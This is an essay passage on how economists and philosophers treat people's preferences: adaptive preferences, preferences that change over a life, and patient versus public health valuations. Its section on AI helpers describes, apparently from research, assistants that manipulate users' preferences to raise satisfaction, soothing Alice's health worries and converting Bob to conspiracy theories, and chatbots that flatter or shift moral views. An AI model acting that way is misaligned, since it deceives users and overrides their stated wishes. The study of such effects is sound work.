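Economists usually avoid these problems by assuming that people care only about what they themselves get. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that they leave out altruism and jealousy so that the division of resources will not depend on how much goodwill or ill will people happen to feel. Fleurbaey's reason is close to Dworkin's worry about unpopular swimmers.

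Manski wants economists to include social preferences, which concern how other people fare and how a society distributes its resources. Experiments have found various such preferences. Manski quotes a review by Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who think it makes little sense to work out the best policy for people who dislike inequality by assuming they care only about their own consumption. In an earlier draft, Manski gives the example of income tax. Taxpayers may care how a tax affects other people's incomes and whether it treats similar people alike, but most studies of the best tax system consider only their own consumption and leisure.

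Social preferences can be hard to detect from what people do. Manski shows that, under certain conditions, people in a large population make the same choices whether or not they care about equity, because no single person's choice noticeably changes the overall distribution. Suppose a nurse would give up $500 a year to live in a more equal country. She may still choose her working hours and groceries only for her own benefit, because nothing she does alone will make the country more equal. Her preference would affect her decision only if she were choosing a policy for everyone. An economist who looked only at her hours and groceries would wrongly conclude that she does not care about inequality.

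Economists could ask her instead, but they would have to ask precisely, because "equity" can mean incompatible things. Manski gives the example of a treatment that works better for some groups than others. If it cures 80 percent of patients in one group and 40 percent in another, treating half of each group cures 40 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second. To cure 40 percent of both, doctors would have to treat half of the first group and everyone in the second. A patient who says she wants equity might mean equal rates of treatment or equal rates of recovery.

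Manski focuses on preferences for equity, but he acknowledges that some people want more inequality or favour discrimination against certain groups. He argues that economists should include social preferences because they should respect the preferences people actually have, and this reasoning applies to hostile preferences too. An economist who counts the nurse's wish to help the poor, but not her neighbour's wish to keep a minority poor, needs a moral reason for the difference, such as Harsanyi's or Goodin's.

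## Preferences shaped by hardship and preferences that change

Manski wants economists to respect people's actual preferences. This is harder when those preferences result from the conditions a helper hopes to change. A woman who has never had enough to eat may tell a charity that she needs no more than she gets. If the charity takes her at her word, it may give its food to someone less deprived who has learned to expect more. Preferences also change after a marriage or a new career, and sometimes because of the helper.

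### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people lower or redirect to fit limited options. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he cannot have them, not because he has learned anything about them. Elster saw this as a problem for utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy preferences. These utilitarians would have to conclude that keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he would not eat them anyway.

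Suppose a girl's desire to go to school has a strength of 10, but there is no school nearby. On a theory that adds satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, this desire counts for −10. If the government builds a school, the total rises to 10. If the girl simply stops wanting to go, it rises to 0. On this theory, giving up the desire helps her half as much as getting the school would, at no cost to the government.

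Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so neither their happiness nor their desires reflect how badly off they are. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, but fewer than 3 percent of those surveyed said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with almost half of the widowers.

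In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They did not consider themselves malnourished, and they did not protest until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

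These women lacked information, among other things. Someone who does not know she is malnourished has an uninformed preference, and telling her may be enough to change it. Adaptation is a separate problem when a person knows the facts and still wants very little.

### The woman who eats last

Suppose a woman in a poor household serves her husband and sons first and eats what is left. She knows she is underweight, but she tells a charity that she prefers things this way. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with her preference.

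Elster thinks a preference can be faulty because of how it arose. The fox's mind changed without his noticing, whereas a Stoic deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have. To apply this account, the charity would have to find out whether the woman reasoned her way to her preference or came to it without noticing, and she may not know herself. The account would also exclude too many preferences. A man too short to play professional basketball may have come to love coaching by the same unconscious process, but that is no reason to discount his preference.

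Nussbaum looks instead at what the preference is for. She lists capabilities that everyone should have, including the capability to be well nourished, and holds that a preference for less does not excuse a government from providing them. The charity can then decide the woman's case quickly, since she is going hungry. Nussbaum's view also allows religious fasting, because someone who fasts could eat if she chose. But the history of the preference no longer matters much, because the charity is relying on an objective list and would reach the same conclusion if the woman had preferred hunger since birth.

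On another account, her preference is flawed if she would drop it given better options. The charity can test this by supplying enough food for the whole family and seeing whether she eats more. If she does, however, the charity may have misunderstood her from the start. She may never have preferred hunger to being fed, and may only have preferred going hungry herself to seeing her sons go hungry. If she still eats little when there is plenty, because she believes women deserve less, her preference passes the test, although it looks more worrying than before.

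The philosopher Serene Khader combines parts of these accounts in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and would probably be given up after reflection and in better conditions. She also argues that many preferences outsiders call adaptive are sensible bargains. By eating last, the woman may keep her husband's goodwill and make sure her sons are strong enough to support her in old age. She gives up one part of her well-being to protect another, and may be choosing the best option she has.

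If Khader is right about this woman, telling her that she deserves more food will achieve little, because she may already think so. The charity would do better to change the terms of the bargain, for instance by helping her earn her own income. It should also ask her what trouble accepting help could cause, because a food parcel addressed to her alone might start a quarrel that leaves her worse off.

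Calling preferences adaptive can also become a way to ignore the people a charity means to help. The families in IDinsight's survey lived on a few hundred dollars a year, so an official could dismiss almost anything they said as a product of poverty and substitute an expert's opinion. The poorest people would then have the least say. Suspecting that a preference is adaptive is a good reason to offer someone more options and ask again, but a much weaker reason to overrule her, especially when the helper doesn't yet know what options she had.

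### Would marriage be better?

Preferences can change without hardship, and neither the old preference nor the new one has to be a mistake. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who can take a teaching job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In Bykvist's other example, a man will come to prefer the life he didn't choose. He will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and prefer to be single if he marries, but will have less exacting standards and prefer to be married if he stays single.

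A person's preferences can change with the life he leads, but judging which life is better for him seems to require a fixed standard. Bykvist shows that two plausible principles about such cases can contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for a person exactly when he would have a positive attitude to it while leading it. The second is that one life is better for a person than another if he would prefer it whichever of the two he led.

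The table uses one of Bykvist's sets of numbers for a man who would prefer being single in either case. Positive numbers mean liking a life, negative numbers mean disliking it, and zero means indifference.

| | His attitude to being single | His attitude to being married |
|---|---|---|
| If he is single | 0 | −2 |
| If he is married | 8 | 6 |

1. If he were single, he would be indifferent to his life, so being single is not good for him.
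2. If he were married, he would like his life, so being married is good for him.
3. A life that is not good for him cannot be better for him than one that is, so being single is not better.
4. But he would prefer being single whichever life he led, so being single is better.

Bykvist thinks that only some of a well-informed man's desires would be the same in either life. If a man wants to marry on condition that he will still be glad of it, he will lose the desire when he learns that he won't be. Ideals do not depend on this condition. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest in the future even if he stops caring about honesty.

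Relying on a person's actual preferences does not help either. The philosopher would be better off in whichever place he chose, Oxford or Sweden, so he would have to know where he was going to go before he could work out where he should go.

An economist who keeps the principle about preferences and gives up the one about liking one's life faces two problems. First, suppose a man would hate two possible lives equally if he led the first, and love them equally if he led the second. He would be indifferent between them in either case, so the principle implies that they are equally good, although he would be miserable in the first and delighted in the second. Second, with three possible lives, the principle can rank the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

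Bykvist's solution is to give up that principle. He compares how much the man would like being single if he were single with how much he would like being married if he were married. In the table, these numbers are 0 and 6, so marriage is better. In the original dilemma, the single man rates being single at −2 and marriage at 0, while the married man's ratings are the same as in the table. Marriage is still better, at 6 compared with −2, even though the married man will wish he were single.

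This rule gives a consistent answer, but it requires a way to compare the feelings of a person's different possible selves. It also favours any life that makes a person easy to please. If years of hunger led the woman who eats last to love her life, the rule would count that life as good. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he compares are already rational and autonomous, so someone applying his rule must first decide which preferences hardship has made irrational or non-autonomous.

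### Old preferences and new ones

Bykvist sets aside preferences that change during a life. Dorsey (2011) describes one such change in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*. In 2010 someone wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 she develops an aversion to the idea, but in 2012 somebody forces her to climb. If satisfying a desire benefits a person when she has the desire, as Dorsey suggests, the climb benefits her in 2010 and harms her in 2012.

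Many people would deny that the climb does her any good. One explanation is that she wanted to climb only if she still wanted to when the time came. But a monk who vows to remain celibate may want to keep his vow even if he later loses his faith. According to the Oxford Podcasts talk *Past Desires and Well-being*, desire theorists should not accept that satisfying a past desire like the monk's adds to a person's present well-being either.

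Future preferences are harder to ignore, because people know they will have to live with the results of their choices. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would lose his love of art and come to value success in finance. His case differs from that of the painter whose aunt could pay for an accountancy course, because the artist's values would change along with his job.

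Voorhoeve points out that people have preferences about which preferences to have. A committed artist wants to go on caring about art, and a good friend wants to go on caring about her friend. Voorhoeve calls these extended preferences because they cover both a person's circumstances and the tastes and values the person has in them. He measures them with gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, on a scale where the worst combination of circumstances, tastes and values is 0 and the best is 1.

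| | Score by the artist's values | Score by the banker's values |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist who loves art | 0.8 | not given |
| Successful banker who loves banking | 0.3 | 1 |

If the artist's present preferences decide, he should stay an artist, by 0.8 to 0.3. This respects his wish not to turn into someone who cares only about finance. But suppose he changes anyway, without coercion or manipulation, and is happy with the result. Judged by his earlier preferences, turning him back into an artist would then count as a benefit, although he would now hate the idea.

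If each life is scored by the preferences he would have while leading it, he should become a banker, because that life scores 1 and the alternative scores 0.8. This rule avoids judging him by values he has lost, but it gives no weight to his interest in keeping his current values. It also treats helping him keep them as less useful than helping him acquire values that are easier to satisfy.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). The person deciding gives weights to her past, present and future selves, multiplies each self's utility for an outcome by its weight, and adds up the results. If the artist's values have weight w and the banker's have the rest, becoming a banker scores:

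0.3 × w + 1 × (1 − w) = 1 − 0.7w

Remaining an artist scores 0.8, because his values then stay the same. Banking scores higher if w is less than 2/7, or about 29 percent. If he weighted each set of values by how long he held it, ten years as an artist and thirty as a banker would make w 0.25, so banking would score 0.825. With twenty years of each, banking would score only 0.65. The calculation treats a score of 1 as equally valuable to both selves, which is as hard to justify as treating it as equally valuable to two different people.

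Voorhoeve objects to weighting by time. Suppose the man has an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. Under this weighting, evening classes in art appreciation might count as good for him during those ten years, even if he saw no value in them. Weighting by time also means that the longer a change in values lasts, the more weight the new values get in judging whether the change was good for him.

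Voorhoeve concludes that no measure based on preferences fully respects people's own views of their welfare. He suggests measuring welfare with a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure and success in one's main projects, together with the means to keep or develop the values one wants. This goes far towards an objective list, but he chooses the items because many people would endorse them.

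A helper who cares about autonomy can treat the man's wish to remain an artist as a reason not to push him into business school. Once he has freely become a banker, that earlier wish is no longer a reason to push him to return to art. This leaves the decision with him at each stage, though it does not settle which life is better for him.

### Choices one cannot imagine

The artist has some idea of what bankers value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices where people lack even a rough idea of what they would come to value. Her main example is having a first child. She argues that a childless woman cannot know what being a parent would be like for her, and that becoming one may change what she cares about most. The woman therefore cannot assign a utility to parenthood by imagining it.

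She could ask other parents instead. If 80 percent of parents like her were glad they had children, she could treat this as an 80 percent chance that she would be glad too. Pettigrew defends calculating with uncertain utilities in this way. L. A. Paul replies that a person who bases her decision on such figures is no longer choosing from her own point of view. Paul suggests people ask themselves whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

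The figures can reduce the woman's ignorance, but they don't address the change in her preferences. Parents judge their choice with values that parenthood may have given them, just as Levitt's participants judged their decisions after living with the results. Even if the woman learns that she would probably be glad she became a parent, she still has to decide how much her future self's approval should matter to her now.

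### Helpers that change what people want

A helper who can influence someone's preferences can satisfy them either by giving her what she wants or by changing her preferences to match what she gets. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to order fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because this works better than nagging her. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but when she made the original request, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

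Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a model in which the system's actions can change the person's preferences as well as the world. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates each showing at −100. After the first, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further showing at 100. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times, and doing nothing would score 0.

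| Whose preferences count | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

A system that maximises Bob's ratings at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in cases with a single irreversible change in preferences, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if it would raise the person's average satisfaction in the long run. Planning fewer steps ahead does not reliably solve the problem, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait that pleases people now but puts them off later.

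They compare eight objectives that designers could give a system. Several resemble the philosophers' rules, and each has a serious drawback.

| What the system maximises | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction by the preferences held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Satisfaction by final preferences | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
| Satisfaction by initial preferences | Can lock people into old views, or make their later selves miserable |
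| Satisfaction by the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on improving those preferences, and can still change people |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences would have developed | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone must choose the set, and pursuing it may change the person |
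| An outcome at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have, and that no other such outcome improves on | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the drawback of serving a person's initial preferences with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial preferences would keep urging him to write poetry long after he had come to loathe it. This drawback is easy to miss because a system that ignores later preferences might seem to have no reason to change them.

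According to Carroll and colleagues, designers often choose one of these objectives without realising it. Recommendation systems that maximise engagement over time come closest to judging each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to using their final preferences, so it can reward flattery.

The mathematics does not distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. If the system gave Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and then loved, the numbers could be the same, but many people would approve. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change between one survey and the next. It recommends following changes that reflect a well-formed view and being more willing to ignore other changes, for instance when someone has stopped considering all the information. Designers still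 have to work out which kind of change has occurred.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think the last objective in the table would often recommend inaction in practice. They propose that designers limit how systems influence people, since some influence is inevitable. For example, a system should not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper values, or leave her with too much regret. A limit on regret alone would be a poor safeguard, because Bob does not regret becoming a conspiracy theorist. The proposal therefore depends on its other limits, such as how far a system may shift people's preferences and beliefs, and somebody has to decide how strict those limits should be.

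Commercial pressure makes it harder to leave that decision to the companies. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours systems that learn what each user wants, but warns that they could gradually shift those wants in directions that are commercially or politically useful. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem to whole populations, whose values also change between generations and when conditions change suddenly. An assistant that keeps serving the preferences it first inferred could stop matching what its users want, even if it never manipulated anyone.

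### How far a conversation can shift people

Recent experiments have tested whether chatbots influence people in the way these models assume. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to lower ratings above the middle of a nine-point scale and raise those below it. They discussed other acts with a neutral chatbot.

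Average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately after the chatbot argued for stricter judgements, and were 4.7 two weeks later. They fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when it argued for leniency, and then to 6.8. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant. Extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this because their ratings started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation.

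Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied chatbots that, like those most people use, had no instructions to change users' morals. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first spent up to ten minutes discussing the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. The others read a fixed text that the researchers had put together from the same models' output.

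Immediately afterwards, participants who had talked to a chatbot gave personal interests more importance relative to social ones than those who had read the text. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. An assistant that asked people about their values at the end of a conversation could therefore record a shift that the conversation had just caused. Asking before the conversation and again some days later would help separate lasting preferences from temporary ones.

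Better timing would not resolve Alice's case, because her preferences may have changed permanently. Her first request was partly that the assistant not obey her future preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can state such wishes directly. Alice could then say that she is willing to change her mind about food if she learns something new, but not because the assistant has made her feel better about ignoring her doctor. She might later withdraw that condition too, and the assistant would need to determine whether its own reassurance was the reason.

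## Whose preferences are asked for and counted

An assistant that serves only Alice has only her preferences to ask about, though it may be unclear when to ask, but a health service has to choose whose preferences to ask about. To learn how bad it is to live with chronic back pain, it can ask people who have the condition, or ask the taxpayers who fund the treatment to imagine having it. The two groups give different answers, and the difference can decide which treatments the service pays for.

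### How one number changes a ranking

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They multiply the time a person spends in a state of health by that state's value on a scale from death (0) to full health (1). Patients usually describe their state by filling in the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels of severity for each, which makes 243 possible states. Economists then look up the value of the patient's state in a table called a "value set". In most countries, those values come from members of the public who imagined being in some of the states and answered time trade-off or similar questions about them.

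van Dongen, van Hooff and colleagues (2019), in *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, compared the two sources for 5,037 patients with chronic back pain at a Dutch hospital. The patients rated their own health from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the ratings to the scale from death to full health. The average was 0.515. When the researchers looked up the same patients' questionnaire answers in a value set based on 205 members of the Dutch public, the average was 0.445. The patients had not rated death or full health, so the researchers borrowed those two ratings from a survey of the general public, and the patients' figure is not purely their own.

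The effect of this gap depends on what a treatment does:

Gain from a cure = years cured × (1 − value of living with the condition)

Gain from a longer life = extra years × value of living with the condition

Suppose a health service can afford one of two treatments that cost the same. One cures a patient's back pain for ten years. The other is a heart operation that gives someone with equally bad back pain eleven more years of life but leaves the pain as it is.

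| | Public's value (0.445) | Patients' value (0.515) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years without back pain | 5.55 QALYs | 4.85 QALYs |
| Eleven more years with back pain | 4.90 QALYs | 5.67 QALYs |

Using the public's value puts the cure first, while using the patients' value puts the heart operation first. The better people say their lives with a condition are, the smaller the apparent benefit of curing it and the larger the apparent benefit of keeping them alive.

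The choice can also determine whether a single treatment gets funded. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service in England, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, as NICE (2026) announced in April. If the cure cost £180,000, it would cost about £32,400 per QALY using the public's value, which is within that range, and about £37,100 using the patients' value, which is above it.

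### Why patients and the public disagree

*Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) discusses several reasons why patients usually value their own health more highly than the public does. One is that people with a lasting illness adapt. They learn to use a walking stick, take up pastimes they can still manage, and come to care about different things. Members of the public tend to underestimate how far they would adapt because they imagine the change itself. When asked about blindness, they may think about going blind rather than having been blind for ten years.

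The public also has little information to judge from. Respondents read a few lines about mobility and pain that leave out friends, work and everything else the illness may not affect, so they focus on what it takes away. Patients may interpret the same lines differently. One patient with a spinal injury reported taking "walking" to mean "wheeling".

People who are far from a health state find it hard to see small differences within it. *Whom should we ask* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) quotes an example from earlier work in which a healthy person may think paralysis down one side of the body is about equally terrible with or without the loss of speech. For someone who is paralysed, being able to speak makes an enormous difference. Patients can have similar trouble with the time trade-off, which requires them to compare their lives with full health. A man who has had lung disease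 for twenty years may find full health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds lung disease. Patients also change their standards. An elderly woman may rate her health 80 out of 100 because it is good for her age.

Patients do not value every condition more highly than the public does. Brazier and colleagues cite some evidence that people who have had mental health problems give these problems more weight than others do. In large Swedish and Chinese surveys where people valued their own health, anxiety and depression lowered their ratings more than any other problem on the questionnaire. A health service that switched to these values might therefore spend less on curing physical disabilities and more on treating depression.

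The gap also varies between patients with the same condition. van Dongen and colleagues found that it was 0.022 larger among back-pain patients with support from family and friends, and 0.037 smaller among those with other illnesses. If support helps people adapt, a service that used each group's own values would calculate less benefit from curing the patients with supportive families. The researchers consider such differences in priority unacceptable.

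### Knowing what an illness is like and deciding what to pay for

Helgesson and colleagues systematically reviewed the arguments about whether to use patients' or the public's valuations of health. They found 82 papers that argued for one side, and sorted the arguments into 16 for patients and 19 for the public. They then considered whether the arguments help to show which group values a state of health more accurately. The table gives their assessment of the main arguments.

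| Argument | Whose values it favours | Does it bear on accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Patients know what the illness is like | Patients' | Yes |
| The public overlooks adaptation and dwells on losses | Patients' | Yes |
| Patients deny or forget how much they have lost | The public's | Yes |
| Patients have an interest in getting treatment | The public's | Yes in theory, but their answers suggest otherwise |
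| Taxpayers should decide how to spend their money | The public's | No |
| Public decisions should reflect society's preferences | The public's | No |
| Using these values is better for patients | Both sides claim this | No |

About 50 of the papers made the first argument, and more than two dozen made the one about taxpayers. Helgesson and colleagues accept that who should influence health policy is worth discussing, but think it is a separate question from how bad an illness is. Similarly, residents may be entitled to vote on whether their town repairs the school roof before the road, but this does not make them good judges of how badly the roof leaks, so they could ask the teachers before voting.

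The worry about self-interest is that patients might exaggerate how bad their condition is to get treatment. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients usually rate life with their condition higher than the public does, which makes their treatment look less worthwhile. This is a good reply for cures but a weaker one for treatments that prolong life, since patients who want those have a reason to rate life with the condition highly.

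Helgesson and colleagues tentatively conclude that people who have experienced a health state are the most accurate source, mainly because they are better informed. One of the reviewers had previously published values based on experience. The review also acknowledges that the answer depends on what a health state is. If it consists only of how life feels to the patient, the patient can hardly be wrong about it. If it includes what a person is able to do, a healthy observer may notice a loss that the patient no longer feels, much as an outsider may notice that deprivation has led someone not to want certain things.

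Only some kinds of adaptation seem to be real improvements. Brazier and colleagues contrast learning new skills and activities, which society may want to count, with denying one's condition or expecting less from life. A single number cannot distinguish between them, because a former cyclist who has taken up wheelchair racing and a man who has given up hope of leaving his house might both value their health at 0.7.

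One compromise is to tell members of the public more about an illness before they value it. In one study that Brazier and colleagues describe, people gave rheumatoid arthritis a higher value after listening to recordings of patients explaining how they had adapted to it. Discussion alone may not have this effect. A panel of 15 people valued 41 states of health five times over six months, and group discussion without hearing from patients made no significant difference to their values. Brazier and colleagues favour informing the public but admit it is hard to prove that the new values are better informed. Researchers mostly know that the new values are closer to patients' own, which suggests an improvement only if one already trusts patients' values.

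Another compromise is to calculate the benefit of each treatment both ways. This would show decision-makers when the choice of source matters. But in those cases, such as the back-pain cure and the heart operation, they would still have to decide which calculation to follow.

### What the agencies do

In 1996 an influential American panel on cost-effectiveness recommended using the public's values. It imagined a rational public choosing the best policy while "blind to its own self-interest". According to Brazier and colleagues, most national agencies with published guidelines also preferred the public's values by 2017, including those of Australia, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The agencies in Australia, Canada and Scotland also accepted patients' valuations of their own health.

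NICE still uses the public's values, but it now uses a new set of them. In April 2026 it proposed replacing the three-level questionnaire with a five-level version and a new British value set. It adopted the change in August through an interim statement on its methods, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association. NICE (2025) says the new set draws on the preferences of 1,200 people and will best reflect how the public values different states of health.

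The new value set gives higher values on average than the old one. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research organisation OHE, predicts that treatments that prolong life will therefore tend to do better than those that improve its quality. Switching from the public's value to the patients' value had the same effect in the back-pain example. So an agency can change which patients benefit from its decisions even if it keeps asking the public to value health.

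The Dutch Health Care Institute also recommended the public's values in 2019, as van Dongen and colleagues report. The main exception was Sweden, where the Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) used to say that it preferred values from people with a condition to averages from people who had only read a description of it. In *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025), a consultation on new guidelines for subsidising and pricing medicines, TLV proposed repealing its older advice on economic evaluations.

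TLV's new guidelines, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel*, took effect on 1 October 2026 and require companies to start from what patients with the condition report about their own quality of life. Companies can ask patients to value their health directly, or they can have patients fill in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, in which case the company must state which value set it used. TLV no longer states a preference for value sets based on experience. A company could therefore ask patients to describe their health and use the public's values to score the answers, which is roughly what NICE does.

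### People who cannot answer for themselves

Surveys cannot easily capture some people's preferences, most commonly those of young children. Bray, Noyes and colleagues (2017), in *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users*, interviewed 11 children and 24 parents in England and Wales. Seventeen of the parents took part without their child, including all 12 parents of children aged five or younger. The families cared about health and physical functioning, but also about joining in with others and feeling fulfilled, which standard questionnaires largely miss.

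The children's version of the EQ-5D is designed for children to complete from the age of eight, and for adults to complete on behalf of children from the age of four. When a parent fills it in and a researcher scores it with adults' values, the child has neither described her health nor said how much it matters to her. Bray and colleagues found that parents and children mostly agreed, which is somewhat reassuring. But seven of the eleven children were interviewed with a parent and may have echoed the parent, and the study could not check parents' answers for children too young to speak for themselves.

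Adults who lose the capacity to decide usually had preferences about their treatment, though they may never have told anyone. Doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients answered questions about imaginary illnesses and their chosen representatives tried to predict those answers. The representatives were right 68 percent of the time.

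The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a "patient preference predictor". Researchers would survey many people about treatments, then use the answers to predict, from facts such as age, sex and religion, what a patient would want. If 80 percent of patients with the same traits would refuse a ventilator, a doctor who followed the prediction for all of them would be wrong about the other 20 percent. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested instead training a language model on the patient's own writings and records, which might identify some of the patients whose preferences are unusual for their group.

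Critics object that a prediction based on similar people does not respect a patient's autonomy, because it ignores his own reasons. This objection is strongest when his relatives know those reasons. If he has no relatives, or they disagree, the doctor has to guess anyway, and a prediction is at least a guess about the patient's preferences rather than a reflection of the doctor's own.

Accurate prediction may not resolve a conflict between a person's past and present preferences. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed to enjoy every day. He supposed that while she was competent she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. Dworkin thought doctors should follow it, because it expressed her view of what made her life good. Rebecca Dresser replied that Margo could no longer share that view, and that doctors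 should protect the life she now enjoyed. Choosing to train a predictor on what Margo wrote before her illness means siding with Dworkin, because it would predict that she would refuse treatment.

### Animals, possible people and machines

Researchers can learn what animals prefer by offering them choices. In the 1960s a British government committee recommended thick wire floors for hens' cages because it expected fine mesh to hurt the hens' feet. When Barry Hughes and Arthur Black let hens choose in 1973, the hens preferred the fine mesh.

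A simple choice shows which option an animal prefers but not how strongly. To measure strength, researchers make the animal work for access, for instance by pushing open a door, and then make the door heavier. Straw matters a good deal to an animal that keeps pushing as hard for it as for food, while one that gives up as soon as the door gets heavier probably had only a slight preference. In 2001 Georgia Mason and colleagues tested farmed mink in this way with several resources, including toys, extra nesting places and a pool of water. The mink worked hardest for the pool. When the researchers shut them out of it, a stress hormone in their urine rose about as much as when they were denied food.

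Choice tests with animals have some of the same weaknesses as choice data from people. Marian Dawkins found that hens accustomed to battery cages at first chose a cage over an outdoor run, but came to prefer the run after spending time in it. Animals may also work for things that harm them, such as food that makes them ill. Researchers can reduce these problems by letting animals experience each option and measuring their health as well as their choices.

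People who might exist in the future raise a different problem, because present decisions partly determine whether they will have any preferences. The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998) that creating a preference and then satisfying it does no good. He imagined giving Kate a pill that makes her want the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House to be red, and then painting the tree red. She gets what she wants, but this hardly seems to do her a favour. On Fehige's view, called antifrustrationism, what matters is avoiding frustrated preferences.

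Suppose a couple could have a child whose satisfied preferences would have a total strength of 100 and whose frustrated preferences would have a total strength of 10. If we subtract frustration from satisfaction, the child's life scores 90. On Fehige's view it scores −10, while having no child scores 0. Judged only by the child's own preferences, a life with even one frustrated wish is therefore worse than no life. Many people find this impossible to accept. A defender can reply that the couple's wish for a child also counts, but then the value of a happy life depends on whether someone else wanted it.

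Antifrustrationism gives a plausible account of Parfit's addict, who gains nothing from having each new craving satisfied. It is less plausible for the girl who has no school nearby. Building the school would remove her frustration, but so would getting her to stop wanting an education, and antifrustrationism counts the two as equally good for her. Someone who thinks she would gain more from the school needs to believe either that satisfying her existing desire has positive value or that education is good for her whatever she wants.

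Some philosophers argue that AI systems could also have interests that count. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues claim there is a realistic possibility that some systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that either could give them moral status. Whether agency without consciousness is enough depends partly on the theory of well-being, since a hedonist would not think a system without feelings could be harmed. On either view, a system's answers about what it wants are weak evidence of its interests, because developers train systems on what people have written about their own wants.

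### Who ends up being asked

Even after an institution decides whose preferences count, it learns only from the people it manages to ask. Surveys in which people value their own health miss many of the sickest, who may be unable or unwilling to take part. Brazier and colleagues report that only 0.1 percent of respondents in the Swedish survey had the most severe mobility problems. The five-level questionnaire has 3,125 possible health states, and most are so rare that researchers might have to screen a million people to find 200 in any one of them. If the people who feel worst are also the least likely to reply, severe illness will look better than it is. Checks on whether people understand the questions, like IDinsight's, also exclude people who fail them.

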